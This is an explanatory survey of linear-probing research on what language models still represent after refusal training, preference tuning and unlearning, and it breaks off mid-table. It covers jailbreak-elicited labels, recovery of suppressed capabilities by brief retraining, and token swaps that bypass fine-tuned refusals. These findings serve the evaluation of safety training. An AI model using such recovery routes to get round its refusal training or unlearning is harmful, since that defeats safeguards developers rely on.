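# What linear probes can still read in language models after safety fine-tuning and unlearning

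## What does it mean to read a suppressed concept from a model's activations?

Linear probing tests what information a neural network holds in its internal state. A researcher runs texts through the network, records the vectors of numbers it computes on the way to its output, and fits a linear formula that predicts some property from those vectors. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research into how neural networks work internally, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) count such probes among the field's most widely used tools.

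Developers train language models to decline certain requests, to give the kinds of answers human judges prefer, and sometimes to lose a body of knowledge altogether. When a model stops answering a question after such training, it may have lost the answer, or it may still compute something close to the answer and then produce a refusal. Researchers can't tell which happened from the refusal alone, so they examine the model's activations. Their findings depend on how they examine them and on what they count as "the answer".

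### From text to an answer

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. To write an answer, the model picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the computation.

Inside the model, each token starts out as a vector of some thousands of numbers. This vector passes through a stack of layers, 32 of them in a model such as LLaMA2-7B. A layer has two parts: an attention module, which brings in information from other positions in the text, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that transforms the vector at each position separately. Neither part replaces the vector. Each adds its result to what is already there. Leaving out some rescaling steps, the vector h after layer l is

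h′ = hₗ₋₁ + Attn(hₗ₋₁), then hₗ = h′ + MLP(h′)

Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. The vector at one layer and one token position is the model's activation (or hidden state) at that point, and a probe takes this vector as input.

The output layer comes after the last layer and multiplies the final activation by a matrix to give one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) divides the model into the parameters that compute the final activation and those that turn it into scores. The term "readout" is broader and covers the later part of the model, up to and including the output layer, that turns activations into token probabilities.

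A model's answer shows very little of the computation behind it. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives an example with two possible answers, A and B. Suppose the model always scores A higher and so always outputs A, but B's score rises a little whenever B is correct. The output then carries no information about which answer is correct, even though the scores used to choose it determine the correct answer completely.

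### What each kind of training tries to change

Safety training starts from a base model or a model derived from one. A base model has learned to predict the next token on a very large body of text and has had no instruction or safety training.

Refusal training teaches a model to decline certain requests. In its simplest form, the developer mixes harmful prompts paired with written refusals and ordinary instructions paired with good responses, then trains the model to imitate the responses. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, use the standard loss for text prediction, −Σ log π(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁), averaged over pairs of a prompt x and a target response y, where π is the probability that the model assigns to each next token of the response. With just 20,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 refusals, they trained two models of seven and eight billion parameters to turn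 down more than 90% of toxic prompts. The loss depends only on the probabilities of output tokens and has no term for the knowledge behind the refused answer, which is one reason to suspect that such training changes what the model says but little of what it had already learned. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, taught three models to refuse by imitation, by imitation of written safety reasoning and by preference training, and found that the method changes how the model computes a refusal internally.

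Preference tuning trains a language model on judgements of which answers are better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and the developer fits a separate reward model r to their choices. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives the standard formula, in which the probability that people prefer answer y₁ to answer y₂ is σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where x is the prompt and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Reinforcement learning then makes high-reward answers more probable and low-reward answers less so. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov et al., 2023) introduced the method of the same name (DPO), which skips the reward model and adjusts the language model on the pairs directly. Preference tuning can change the opinions a model expresses as well as its responses to dangerous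 requests. If the judges prefer balanced answers to political questions, the model will learn to give them, even if it picked up a one-sided tendency in pretraining.

Unlearning tries to remove the knowledge itself. The developer specifies a forget set, which contains what the model should lose, and a retain set, on which its behaviour should not change. Retraining from scratch without the forget set would achieve this but takes a great deal of compute, so practical methods start from the trained model and minimise a combined loss. *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (2026) writes this loss as L(forget) + λ·L(retain), where λ sets the weight of the retain term. The forget term differs between methods. Gradient ascent uses the negative of the ordinary training loss on the forget set, while RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning) pushes the activations on forget-set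 text towards a random vector.

Papers differ somewhat on what counts as successful unlearning. *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* asks for a model indistinguishable from a retrained one. *SoK*, a survey of unlearning methods by Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), defines the task as bringing the model's output probabilities close to those of a retrained model. A model could meet the survey's definition and still carry the forgotten content in its activations. Ren and colleagues accept this, and they sort methods by whether they are intended to remove knowledge or only suppress it. They class RMU as suppression, along with training a model to answer "I don't know".

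### How a linear probe works

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the term "probe" for their work on image classifiers and compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. The comparison is especially apt because a probe takes a reading without changing the model, whose parameters stay frozen while the probe's are fitted.

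The researcher starts with n inputs and a label for each, runs the inputs through the model, and saves the activation at one layer and one token position, often the last token of the input. This gives a table A with n rows and d columns, where d is the length of an activation, and a list y of n labels. If the label is a number, such as a percentage, the usual probe is ridge regression. It predicts w·h for an activation h, and Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025), in *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, give the solution for the weights:

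w = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹Aᵀy

Here λ sets the penalty on large weights (it is unrelated to the λ of unlearning) and I is the identity matrix. The penalty matters because an activation may have several thousand entries while the researcher has only a few hundred examples. With more weights than examples, a regression without a penalty can usually fit any labels perfectly, even random ones.

If the label is one of two classes, the usual probe is logistic regression, which predicts

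P(class 1 | h) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

With more than two classes, the probe computes softmax(Wh + b), where W has one row of weights per class. The researcher picks the weights that minimise the cross-entropy, the average of −log P(correct label). Alain and Bengio note that this problem is convex, so fitting cannot get stuck in a poor local solution. The vector w is a direction in activation space, and the probe's score measures how far an activation lies along it.

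A probe's performance on the examples used to fit it means almost nothing, so the researcher sets some examples aside, fits the probe on the rest, and reports its accuracy on the held-out set or, for numerical labels, its correlation with the true values. Linear decodability means success on those held-out examples, compared with chance and with control models. However, if the two sets contain different wordings of the same fact, the probe can score well by memorizing that fact.

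Each probe is fitted to the activations of one layer. Researchers generally fit one at every layer, since a property may become readable in the middle layers and then harder to read near the output. Shrivastava and Holtzman report the layer with the highest correlation, and Barez and colleagues advise looking at the trend across layers as well as the peak.

Small held-out sets often give misleading results. Suppose a probe picks the right option out of four on 56 of 200 held-out questions. That is 28%, and guessing gives 25% on average. The standard error of a guesser's score is √(0.25 × 0.75 / 200), or about 3 percentage points, so the probe is one standard error above chance. Pure guessing does at least that well a little under one time in five, so the result doesn't show that the probe can read the knowledge. It doesn't show that the knowledge is gone either, because a probe with a true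 accuracy of 33% could score 28% on 200 questions. The probe would need 63 correct answers to be two standard errors above chance. With 2,000 questions, the same 28% would be three standard errors above chance.

Picking the best-scoring layer makes this problem worse. If probes on 32 layers all perform at chance and their scores are independent, the highest score will average about 31%. Neighbouring layers are similar, so the real inflation is smaller, but a peak of 30% is still no stronger evidence than the 28% was. Researchers can avoid this inflation by choosing the layer on one set of questions and reporting the score on another.

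### Why use so weak an instrument?

A linear probe is one of the simplest classifiers. A large neural network fitted to the same activations would find more, but some of what it found might be its own work. It could learn to compute a concept that the language model itself doesn't represent.

Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a photograph of a lion. The raw file, printed as hexadecimal digits, has at least as much information about the lion as the picture does, but the lion is much harder to recognize from the digits. Similarly, a network's layers can put information about the input into a more convenient form, but they cannot add any. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, proved that if no two sentences produce the same activations in BERT, an earlier language model, the activations hold just as much information about a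 sentence's grammar as the sentence itself. A probe of unlimited power could therefore extract from the activations anything it could work out from the text, so its success would reveal nothing about the model.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how far a stronger probe can mislead. In part-of-speech tagging, a linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy and a probe with one hidden layer 97.3%. They then gave each word in the vocabulary a random label, creating a control task that a probe can only solve by memorising. The linear probe got 71.2% and the hidden-layer probe 92.8%. The hidden-layer probe's accuracy on the real task could therefore owe much to its own capacity to learn. The linear probe also memorised many of the random labels, but its accuracy was 26 points lower on the control task than on the real one, compared with 4.5 points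 for the hidden-layer probe.

Pimentel and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from their theorem. They argue that if probing means estimating how much information the activations hold, one should always use the best-performing probe, because any weaker one gives an underestimate. They are right under that definition, but the definition should be given up. In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) define information relative to an observer with limited computing power. On their account, computation can create usable information, as when a program turns the hexadecimal digits into a picture. *Conditional probing* (2021) explains that without this limit, when any function may serve as the probe, two representations that map one-to-one onto each other are equally useful, however scrambled one may be.

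It also makes sense to set the limit at linear functions, because the rest of the model can access linearly readable information in one step. Apart from rescaling, attention modules, MLPs and the output layer all start by multiplying an activation by a matrix. Many concepts seem to be linearly readable, although Barez and colleagues also list counterexamples and treat linearity as a useful approximation that holds in some settings.

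A well-controlled probe that succeeds shows that the information is present in an accessible form, but a probe may fail only because the model stores the information in some other form. Barez and colleagues call it a misuse of probes to infer from low accuracy that the information is absent. Their warning is especially important for unlearning, because developers hope the probe will fail.

### Topic, withheld answer and stance

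"The model still represents the suppressed concept" can mean at least three things, and studies often switch between them. Shrivastava and Holtzman ask models questions like "What percentage of construction workers abuse drugs?" because models tend to refuse them. For this question, the activations might encode the topic, which is drug abuse in an occupation. They might also encode the withheld answer, the figure the model would give if it did not refuse. Or they might encode a stance, a stable tendency to favour one side of an evaluative question across wordings and tasks, such as whether employers should test construction workers for drugs.

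Suppose a researcher collects 500 refused questions about drug abuse in various occupations and 500 harmless ones about pay in the same occupations, and fits a logistic probe to tell them apart. The probe will score close to 100% on held-out questions because it detects the topic. The phrase "abuse drugs" appears only in the first group, and any model that can process English will carry that difference in its activations. The probe would do just as well on a model that doesn't encode the rate of drug abuse for any occupation, so its accuracy doesn't show that the refused knowledge survives.

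Reading the withheld answer requires a different design, in which the topic stays the same while the answer varies. The researcher would fit a ridge probe to the percentages for some occupations and test it on others. Each label should be the percentage the model itself would give, whether or not it is true. Shrivastava and Holtzman get such labels with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around refusal training, and they say they do not know the true values.

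Even a perfect score on the percentages would not reveal a model's stance on drug testing, since two models might both put the figure at 15% and still lean opposite ways. Stance is also harder to label. If the researcher labels texts by the side they argue for, the probe learns to recognise an argument in favour of testing, which a model must be able to do to summarise either side fairly. Such a probe still reports a fact about the text, even if the researcher calls the result the model's stance. Labels for the model's own stance have to come from its behaviour, and it is not obvious where to find them once training has made that behaviour neutral. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) lists the need to choose a property in advance among the method's basic limits.

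### Readable, used and recoverable

A positive probe result shows only that the information can be read from the activations, which can be true even when the model answers incorrectly. In one experiment in *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a linear probe on the final layer identified the correct value in 74% of the trials that the model had answered incorrectly, compared with about 2% for guessing.

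Information is used if the model's behaviour depends on it. To test this a researcher has to intervene. Direction ablation removes the part of an activation that lies along the probe's direction w,

h̃ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

and lets the model carry on from the altered activation h̃. A change in the relevant behaviour is evidence of use. No change is weaker evidence of disuse, as Barez and colleagues point out, because the model may hold a second copy elsewhere. With refused knowledge there is a further complication, in that the most obvious behaviour to check, the answer, is the one that training has blocked. The withheld figure might still colour the advice that the model gives to a construction worker, so a test of use has to look at tasks which the model does not refuse.

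A probe can read information that a model doesn't use and miss information that it does. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) describes an image model that counts objects. At certain positions in its final layer, a probe could read the count very well, yet swapping those activations for others had no effect on the model's answer. At corresponding positions in the middle layers, the swap changed the answer, although probes recovered little there. A probe's direction may also mix features that matter to the model's answer with features that matter only to the probe. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) split a true/false probe into component features and disabled them in groups. Disabling features that mattered to both the probe and the model's answer flipped the output in up to 27% of cases, compared with 6% for an equal number that mattered only to the probe.

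Knowledge is recoverable if a little further training brings it back into the model's answers. Reisizadeh and colleagues, for example, train unlearned models for 75 steps on a small part of the forget set, then measure how much they know of the whole set. The test questions should cover facts that are not in the extra training text, since any model can learn what it was just trained on. Recovery depends on the model's parameters, whereas a probe reads only the activations they produce on particular inputs. An answer that a probe can read may therefore still be missing from the outputs after a short round of training, if nothing in that training pushes the readout to use it. A linear probe can also score at chance at every layer of a model that would return to its old answers after a few dozen training steps.

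## Why might fine-tuning change outputs and leave representations in place?

Fine-tuning trains a pretrained model further on a much smaller dataset, usually with a learning rate (the step size of each parameter update) ten to a thousand times lower than in pretraining. This can completely change the model's answers while leaving most of the computation behind them unchanged. According to the shallow-wrapper hypothesis, fine-tuning normally adds a small transformation on top of pretrained capabilities and leaves them intact.

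### The wrapper in small models

The term "wrapper" comes from Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*. They considered three possible effects of fine-tuning on an unwanted capability: it might add a small transformation to the capability (such as a negation), delete it, or strengthen another capability that takes its place. These are hard to tell apart in a large commercial model because nobody has a full list of its capabilities, so Jain and colleagues built small models whose capabilities they knew.

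In their main experiment, Jain and colleagues trained a six-layer transformer with about three million parameters on strings of letters from an artificial grammar. Special tokens at the start of each string specified a task, such as counting the a's, and the model gave the answer at the end. After pretraining the model on several tasks, they fine-tuned it only on counting b's. In some runs, they constructed the fine-tuning data so that every string had exactly one more b than a. A model that can already count a's can then get every answer right by counting them and adding one. If the pretrained capability is a function f, the fine-tuned model computes g(f(x)), where g is a very simple wrapper that, in this case, adds one. They call f weakly relevant to the new task if this shortcut works only on the fine-tuning data, as it does here, and strongly relevant if it works in general.

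When pretraining had included few examples of counting b's, fine-tuning on the rigged data quickly ruined the model's accuracy at counting a's. To test whether the ability was gone, the researchers looked for the neurons whose removal would most reduce the loss on counting a's, and set them to zero. Removing 5 to 15 neurons restored the ability, and accuracy on the fine-tuning task fell correspondingly. The search used the correct counts of a's, so it could have fit the test to some extent, but deleting so few neurons could not have created a counting procedure from nothing. The result held for models fine-tuned at a hundredth of the pretraining learning rate.

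Probing gave similar results. Jain and colleagues fitted a linear probe to the output of each layer, at the position of the answer, to predict the number of a's. In most conditions, the probes were about as accurate on the fine-tuned models as on the pretrained model, with the same trend across layers. Accuracy dropped only when fine-tuning both used the higher learning rate, a tenth of the pretraining rate, and trained a task to which the old capability was weakly relevant.

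Two variants of the experiment are more relevant here, because learning to count b's is not much like learning to refuse. In one, the researchers trained the model to give a wrong answer, the number of b's, whenever the prompt asked for the number of a's. Probes could still read the number of a's, with the same exception as before. In the other variant, three different task tokens all meant "count", and pretraining used two of them only for a's. Fine-tuning on b's used only the third token. Afterwards the model failed to count a's when the prompt contained the third token, but counted them perfectly with either of the other two, provided that counting b's had been common enough in pretraining. Recovering the ability by changing the token resembles a jailbreak. Probes on the middle layers could read the correct number even on the prompts where the model failed.

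Jain and colleagues also retrained their models on the original task, which they call reverse fine-tuning. The old capability came back within 100 to 1,000 steps when it was strongly relevant, and took 3,000 when it was weakly relevant. A model that had only ever learned to count b's needed 4,500 steps and the higher learning rate. The gap between 3,000 and 4,500 steps is modest evidence that the weakly relevant capability survived.

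A further experiment used a 91-million-parameter model that writes children's stories. The researchers trained it in several ways to stop writing plot twists, then fitted probes to tell whether a finished story contained one. The controls were the pretrained model and a model pretrained on data without twists. Probe results for the fine-tuned models stayed close to those for the pretrained model at the lower learning rate and dropped somewhat more at the higher rate. Because these probes detect a property of the text the model is reading, they show that it still recognises twists but don't show that it can still write them. To test writing, the researchers retrained the models. After one version of the fine-tuning, which paired requests for a twist with stories that had none, 12% of the model's stories contained a twist, the same share as for the model pretrained without twists. After 30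 steps of retraining, the share was 56% for the fine-tuned model and 31% for the model pretrained without twists, and after 300 steps it was 69% and 44%.

Jain and colleagues themselves report a limit to the wrapper account. They also compiled transformers directly from a short program for counting a's. After they fine-tuned these models at the highest of four learning rates, reverse fine-tuning could not restore the original ability.

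### A looser claim about pretraining

In 2023, Zhou and colleagues proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which is related to the wrapper account. Under this hypothesis, a model learns nearly all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and alignment only teaches it which format to use when responding to users. To support this, they fine-tuned a pretrained model on 1,000 examples and showed that it then followed instructions well.

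*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) points out that the hypothesis leaves "knowledge" and "capabilities" undefined, so its supporters and critics have often tested different claims. Supporters show that a few examples, a few changed parameters or a good prompt are enough for strong performance. Critics reply that performance on many tasks keeps improving with much more fine-tuning. The paper proposes a definition that covers both observations. It defines the complexity of a task at a given score as the length of the shortest program that reaches that score, and restates the hypothesis as the claim that access to a pretrained model makes this program very short for many hard tasks. On a test of school mathematics, the paper's pretrained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% without adaptation. A program of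 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) raised the largest model's score to 72.2%.

This is good evidence that models acquire most of their capabilities in pretraining, but it is only indirect evidence about suppression. It shows how little one must add to bring out a capability, whereas the wrapper account is about what happens to a capability that training suppresses. Even if a tiny change would be enough to suppress an answer, gradient descent may make a larger one.

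### How an output layer can hide a difference

A model's activations affect its answers only through the readout, so training can change an answer by changing how the readout uses an activation, even if the activation stays much the same. In the extreme case, the readout produces the same output for activations that differ.

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of three tokens, and an activation h produces the logits (1, 0, −1). Suppose also that the output matrix W maps a direction v of length one to Wv = (1, 1, 1). Moving the activation two units along v then adds 2 to every logit, giving (3, 2, 1). The softmax exponentiates each logit and divides by the total, so adding 2 to every logit multiplies the numerator and denominator by e², which cancels. Both activations therefore give the probabilities 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. If h represented "yes" and h + 2v represented "no", nobody could tell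 the two apart from the model's next token, or even from its exact probabilities, but a linear probe with weights v would give readings that differ by 2.

Reisizadeh and colleagues turn this observation into a theorem. They call a unit vector v ε-insensitive if

min over λ of maxᵢ |(Wv)ᵢ − λ| ≤ ε

A step of length one along v adds the same amount λ to every logit, give or take ε. In the example above, ε is zero. If Wv were (1.01, 1, 0.99), ε would be 0.01.

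The theorem concerns one decoding step. Let C be the context (the prompt and the tokens so far), R the activation at the final layer, Z the next token, and S the sensitive concept, such as the correct answer to a question. Reisizadeh and colleagues write the activation as

R = r₀ + (μ_S + ζ)v + ξ

where r₀ is the average activation, μ_S is the average position along v for a given value of S, ζ is the remaining fluctuation along v, and ξ is everything at right angles to v. They assume that ζ and ξ are jointly independent of C and S, and that ζ is normally distributed with mean zero and variance τ². Their measure of leakage is mutual information, written I, which is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. The two bounds are

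I(S; R) ≥ ½ log(1 + N(μ_S)/τ²)

I(S; Z | C) ≤ ε² Var(μ_S)

N is the entropy power, a measure of spread that equals the variance for a normal variable. The lower bound comes from projecting R onto v, which gives, up to a constant, the signal μ_S plus noise ζ. The bound limits how much of the signal the noise can obscure. The upper bound holds because changing the concept from s to s′ shifts every logit by the same amount, which the softmax cancels, plus an error of at most ε|μ_s − μ_s′|. An error this small can change the output distribution only slightly.

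The lower bound does not depend on ε, so the activation can carry any amount of information about the concept even when the output carries none. For example, if μ_S is normal with 15 times the variance of the noise and ε is zero, the activation holds at least ½ log₂ 16 = 2 bits about the concept, while the next token adds none to what the context already gives.

The theorem assumes that the noise ζ is independent of C and S. In an ordinary transformer, the context fixes the activation completely, so C and S determine ζ, and it can be independent of them only if it is constant and therefore not noise. Strictly, then, the theorem describes a stylised model with random noise in its activations. The lower bound is also trivial for a concept with finitely many values, such as a stance for or against something, because the entropy power of μ_S is then zero. Neither problem affects the underlying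 geometry. If two stances are equally common and 4τ apart along v, a threshold halfway between them classifies 97.7% of activations correctly, whatever the output layer does with v.

A more serious concern is that such directions may not exist in real models. A vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens and an activation has only a few thousand entries, so an output matrix with no special structure will have no direction that moves every logit equally. Training would have to create one, at least approximately. Reisizadeh and colleagues support their argument with decoders that recover forgotten answers from hidden layers, but they never measure how insensitive a trained output layer is. Their theorem shows that a gap between output and representation is possible, but not that training produces one. The layers before the output layer can also discard information, and they matter at least as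 much for a probe in the middle of the network.

### Fast suppression and slow drift

Finding out what training does requires tracking outputs and representations together. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) did this in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, over fine-tuning runs of up to ten million steps. They used an artificial language called the Random Hierarchy Model, in which the researcher knows the hidden structure of every sentence. Each sentence starts from one of 24 symbols. A rule replaces that symbol with an ordered pair of symbols, each of which is then replaced in the same way. After four rounds there are 16 symbols, which are the tokens the model reads. At every level a symbol has several possible expansions (six in the main experiment), which Luo and colleagues call synonyms because they are different ways of writing the same thing. No pair can come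 from two different symbols, so every sentence has exactly one derivation.

They pretrained a transformer with 12.6 million parameters on this language. Then they deleted three of the six expansion rules for every symbol, at every level, and continued training on sentences from the reduced grammar. These sentences introduced no new rules, and the loss had no separate penalty for using a deleted one.

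To measure behaviour, Luo and colleagues had the model write sentences, worked out each sentence's derivation under the original grammar, and counted how often a deleted rule appeared. The rate before fine-tuning was one half. To measure representation, they took a sentence from the reduced grammar, replaced one kept rule with a deleted synonym, and computed the overlap between the final-layer activations for the two versions. An overlap near 1 means the model represents the two as equivalent. For comparison, they computed the overlap between sentences that differ in the symbol itself.

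They checked the result with linear probes that predict the symbol at one point in the derivation. They fitted each probe only on sentences with kept rules, then tested it on sentences that express the symbol with a deleted rule. This test is more demanding than most because the probe can succeed only if the model represents the deleted form the same way as the kept ones. Guessing would give an accuracy of 1 in 24, or about 4%.

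The use of deleted rules fell from one half to near zero early in fine-tuning, first at the lowest level of the grammar and last at the top. The overlap stayed close to 1 for orders of magnitude more steps. During this period the model rarely produced the deleted rules but could still interpret them in its context. Given a context full of deleted rules, it predicted a continuation in kept rules almost as well as possible. It usually identified the right symbol and continued with kept rules rather than returning to deleted ones. The overlap fell only much later, and the model lost the ability to use deleted rules in context at the same time.

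Why is suppression so fast? Luo and colleagues analyse a simplified model in which the features from pretraining stay fixed and only a linear readout learns. The first training step changes the logits for a context with hidden symbol h in proportion to

p_new(y | h) − p_old(y | h)

which is the difference between the next-token probabilities in the new data and in the old. Nothing needs to happen to the features, because the readout can reuse them. For rules at level ℓ, the typical size of this difference is proportional to 1/k^(ℓ/2) when k expansions per symbol remain, so suppression should take a time proportional to k^(ℓ/2). With k = 3, the top level should take 3² / 3^½, or about 5.2 times, as long as the bottom one. The measured curves agree with this scaling.

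However, the derivation holds only for the bottom level. Luo and colleagues also trained a linearised copy of the transformer, which cannot form new features, and in that copy the higher levels changed more slowly than in the real network. So a changed readout is only part of the explanation. The features also adapt during the fast phase, even though deleted and kept synonyms continue to share a representation.

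The slow phase instead comes from noise: each training batch is a random sample, so each parameter update is partly random. These experiments use Adam, which changes each parameter by roughly the learning rate η at every step, whatever the size of the gradient. After t steps, a parameter has moved about ηt if its updates all had the same sign, but only about η√t if their signs were random. The number of steps needed to move a given distance is therefore proportional to 1/η when the signs agree and to 1/η² when they are random. At a tenth of the learning rate, suppression should take 10 times as many steps and the loss of the representation 100 times as many.

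Luo and colleagues tested this at three learning rates η spanning a factor of ten. The curves for the use of deleted rules coincided when time was rescaled by η, and the curves for the overlap and the linear probes coincided when it was rescaled by η². They also removed the steady push by dropping a token from the loss once its logit was far enough below the highest one. The use of deleted rules then leveled off at a low level, but the representation decayed exactly as before, so continued suppression did not cause the decay.

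Two common forms of regularisation affect the slow phase but not the fast one. Weight decay shrinks all parameters towards zero, moving them away from their pretrained values over about 1/(ηλ) steps, where λ is the decay strength. If this takes less time than the noise takes to erase the representation, the representation disappears sooner. Penalising distance from the pretrained weights has the opposite effect. When the penalty was strong enough, probe accuracy stayed close to 100% for the whole run, but the model still stopped writing the deleted rules at the usual time, so suppression evidently needs only a small change in the parameters.

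When retrained on the full grammar from a point between the two phases, the model relearned rules at the upper three levels much faster than a new network learned them from scratch. Most of this advantage was gone once the representations had decayed. But relearning had already begun to slow while probe accuracy was still near 100%, because longer fine-tuning had made the deleted rules less and less probable, which took more steps to undo. Knowledge can therefore become harder to recover even when probes still read it just as well. This test used a single random seed.

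### From an artificial grammar to real language

Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment with text. They trained a 34-million-parameter model on documents in which each sentence was randomly in English or French, then fine-tuned it on English alone. It stopped producing French well before step 100. Its representation of French began to deteriorate after about step 100, as measured by comparing the activations for a coherent sentence with those for the same words shuffled. Retraining the model from step 100 restored its French almost immediately, but from step 1,000 onwards this took nearly as long as for a model that had never been trained on French. The results were similar when they fine-tuned on French alone, and when they used English and Turkish instead.

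The order of events is the same as in the artificial grammar, but the gap is much narrower. The model's French was already declining for nearly all of the 100,000 fine-tuning steps.

There is little evidence from models that people actually use. Luo and colleagues fine-tuned two versions of Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model for writing code, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. The models already knew several styles of indentation and several ways of formatting strings, but the fine-tuning data contained only one style of indentation or only one way of formatting strings. They report a similar separation of timescales "in limited cases". All these experiments narrow the training data without contradicting it, and none uses reinforcement learning. When the researchers replaced some of the grammar's rules with new ones, the model instead had to relearn the affected levels in stages. They leave that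 process for later work.

If the pattern does carry over, the wrapper is a temporary stage of training. Two models could refuse equally often and still differ in what a probe can read, because one had more training steps, a higher learning rate or stronger weight decay. This fits part of what Jain and colleagues found. Their probes lost accuracy only at the higher learning rate, and a rate ten times higher should bring on the drift a hundred times sooner. It does not explain why the loss was confined to weakly relevant capabilities, since random noise should damage strongly relevant ones too.

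### When other tasks push a feature out

Noise is not the only thing that can erode a representation. A network has to fit many features into a limited number of dimensions, and a suppressed feature may interfere with the ones it still needs. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, studied this in a toy network, an autoencoder that squeezes 16 input features into four numbers and then reconstructs them:

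x̂ = ReLU(UEx + b)

Here E is the encoder, U is the decoder, and b contains one bias for each output. ReLU replaces negative values with zero. In the central experiment, features A and B lie in opposite directions on the same axis, so a positive value means A and a negative value means B. The researchers then trained the network to stop outputting B while still outputting the other 15 features.

When A and B lie in exactly opposite directions, removing B's direction also removes A. If the directions are only partly opposed, with cosine ρ, a linear edit can delete B and keep A, but it must amplify some activations by a factor of at least 1/√(1 − ρ²). This minimum is about 2.3 for ρ = −0.9 and grows without limit as ρ approaches −1.

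In the first version of the experiment, the encoder stayed frozen and only the decoder and biases could change. Training pushed B's output below the ReLU's threshold, where it became zero. Samanta and colleagues measured detection with the AUROC, the probability that a random input with B scores higher than a random input without it (0.5 is chance). The AUROC was 0.505 after suppression, and restoring only B's bias to its value before suppression raised it to 0.815. The recovery was partial. At a threshold with about 1% false alarms, the network detected only 35.5% of the inputs that contained B.

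The recovery was also selective, since the output rose for inputs with B and hardly at all for inputs without it. Replacing the ReLU with an absolute value also made B's output much larger, but the output responded more strongly to inputs with A alone than to inputs with B alone, and the AUROC was 0.159. An experimenter who tested only inputs containing B would have counted this second intervention as a success.

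A frozen encoder preserves the representation by construction, so letting the encoder learn too is a more informative test. When it learned at the same rate as the decoder, the length of B's direction shrank from 0.2 to 0.0023. Restoring the bias no longer helped (0.501), and the score of a linear probe on the hidden state fell from 0.867 to 0.511. A more flexible classifier built from decision trees still scored 0.722, though a little noise in the hidden state reduced that to chance. A failed linear probe therefore did not prove that B had been deleted, even in a network with a hidden state of only four numbers.

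To find out why a linear probe could no longer read B, Samanta and colleagues started again from the suppressed networks and trained on one part of the loss at a time. Training only on B's own output left most of B's direction in place, with a length of 0.176, while training only on the other 15 outputs reduced the length to 0.0025. B is statistically independent of the other features, so its presence in the shared space disturbs their reconstruction and never helps it. Before suppression, the network needed B in that space to output it. After suppression it no longer does, so accuracy on the other outputs improves if B fades.

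This seems to conflict with Luo and colleagues, who attribute the loss of representations to noise and find no consistent pressure against them. The difference probably lies in the data. Luo and colleagues' reduced grammar never produces a deleted rule, so the deleted rules cannot interfere with anything during fine-tuning, whereas B still appeared in the toy network's inputs. When Samanta and colleagues set B to zero in the training inputs, the length of its direction did not change, and the linear probe still scored 0.702.

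The result from Samanta and colleagues suggests a test for language models, though they do not claim that language models follow the same dynamics. In refusal training, the prompts are about the suppressed topic, and the model has to recognise that topic in order to refuse, so the loss favours keeping it in the activations. The loss does not favour keeping the withheld answer, which may even interfere with other predictions. If this reasoning holds for large models, probes should read the topic of a refused question more reliably than its answer.

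## What can probes read after refusal training and preference tuning?

The main evidence on refused answers comes from Shrivastava and Holtzman, who found that a linear probe can often predict the figures that chat models decline to give. Their results support the claim that much of what a model associates with countries and occupations stays readable after tuning. The results do not establish their stronger conclusion, that instruction tuning suppresses the expression of such information without eliminating it or even moving it elsewhere in the activations.

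### Predicting the answers a model withholds

The experiments used three open chat models: gemma-2-9b-it (about nine billion parameters), gemma-2-2b-it (about two billion) and Yi-6B-Chat (six billion). Each question asked for a number about one of four types of entity: 222 countries and territories, 939 occupations, 2,282 political leaders who held power between 1989 and 2023, and 1,000 invented names of people. Each type had 11 to 14 questions. Some were offensive, such as the average IQ of people from a country, and others were just odd, such as how many hours a politician sleeps.

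The researchers gave the model the sentence "This document describes [entity]" and saved the activation vector at the last token, at every layer. The sentence contains no question, doesn't mention the attribute, and has the same wording for every entity of a type, so a probe can't succeed by detecting the topic of a question. The labels were the numbers the chat model gave under two jailbreaks, one of which always produced an answer, while the other did so in 81% of cases. The researchers dropped the cases without a usable number and reported the ridge probe's correlation on held-out entities at the best layer.

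For gemma-2-9b-it, most correlations were around 0.7 and some were above 0.9. At 0.7, the probe accounts for about half of the variance in the model's answers. Correlations were clearly lower for the two smaller models, although many were still around 0.6. Countries gave the best results on average, and for average IQ the correlation exceeded 0.8 across models. Probes did much worse on political figures and invented names. Shrivastava and Holtzman note that the largest model's better results fit earlier findings about scale, but three models from two families are too few to establish a trend.

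### How much of this is refused knowledge?

The models refused some questions far more often than others. The overall refusal rate was 63%, and the rates for four of the questions about occupations show how uneven it was:

| Question | gemma-2-9b-it | gemma-2-2b-it | Yi-6B-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate of substance abuse | 100% | 99.9% | 26% |
| Average IQ | 80% | 84% | 22% |
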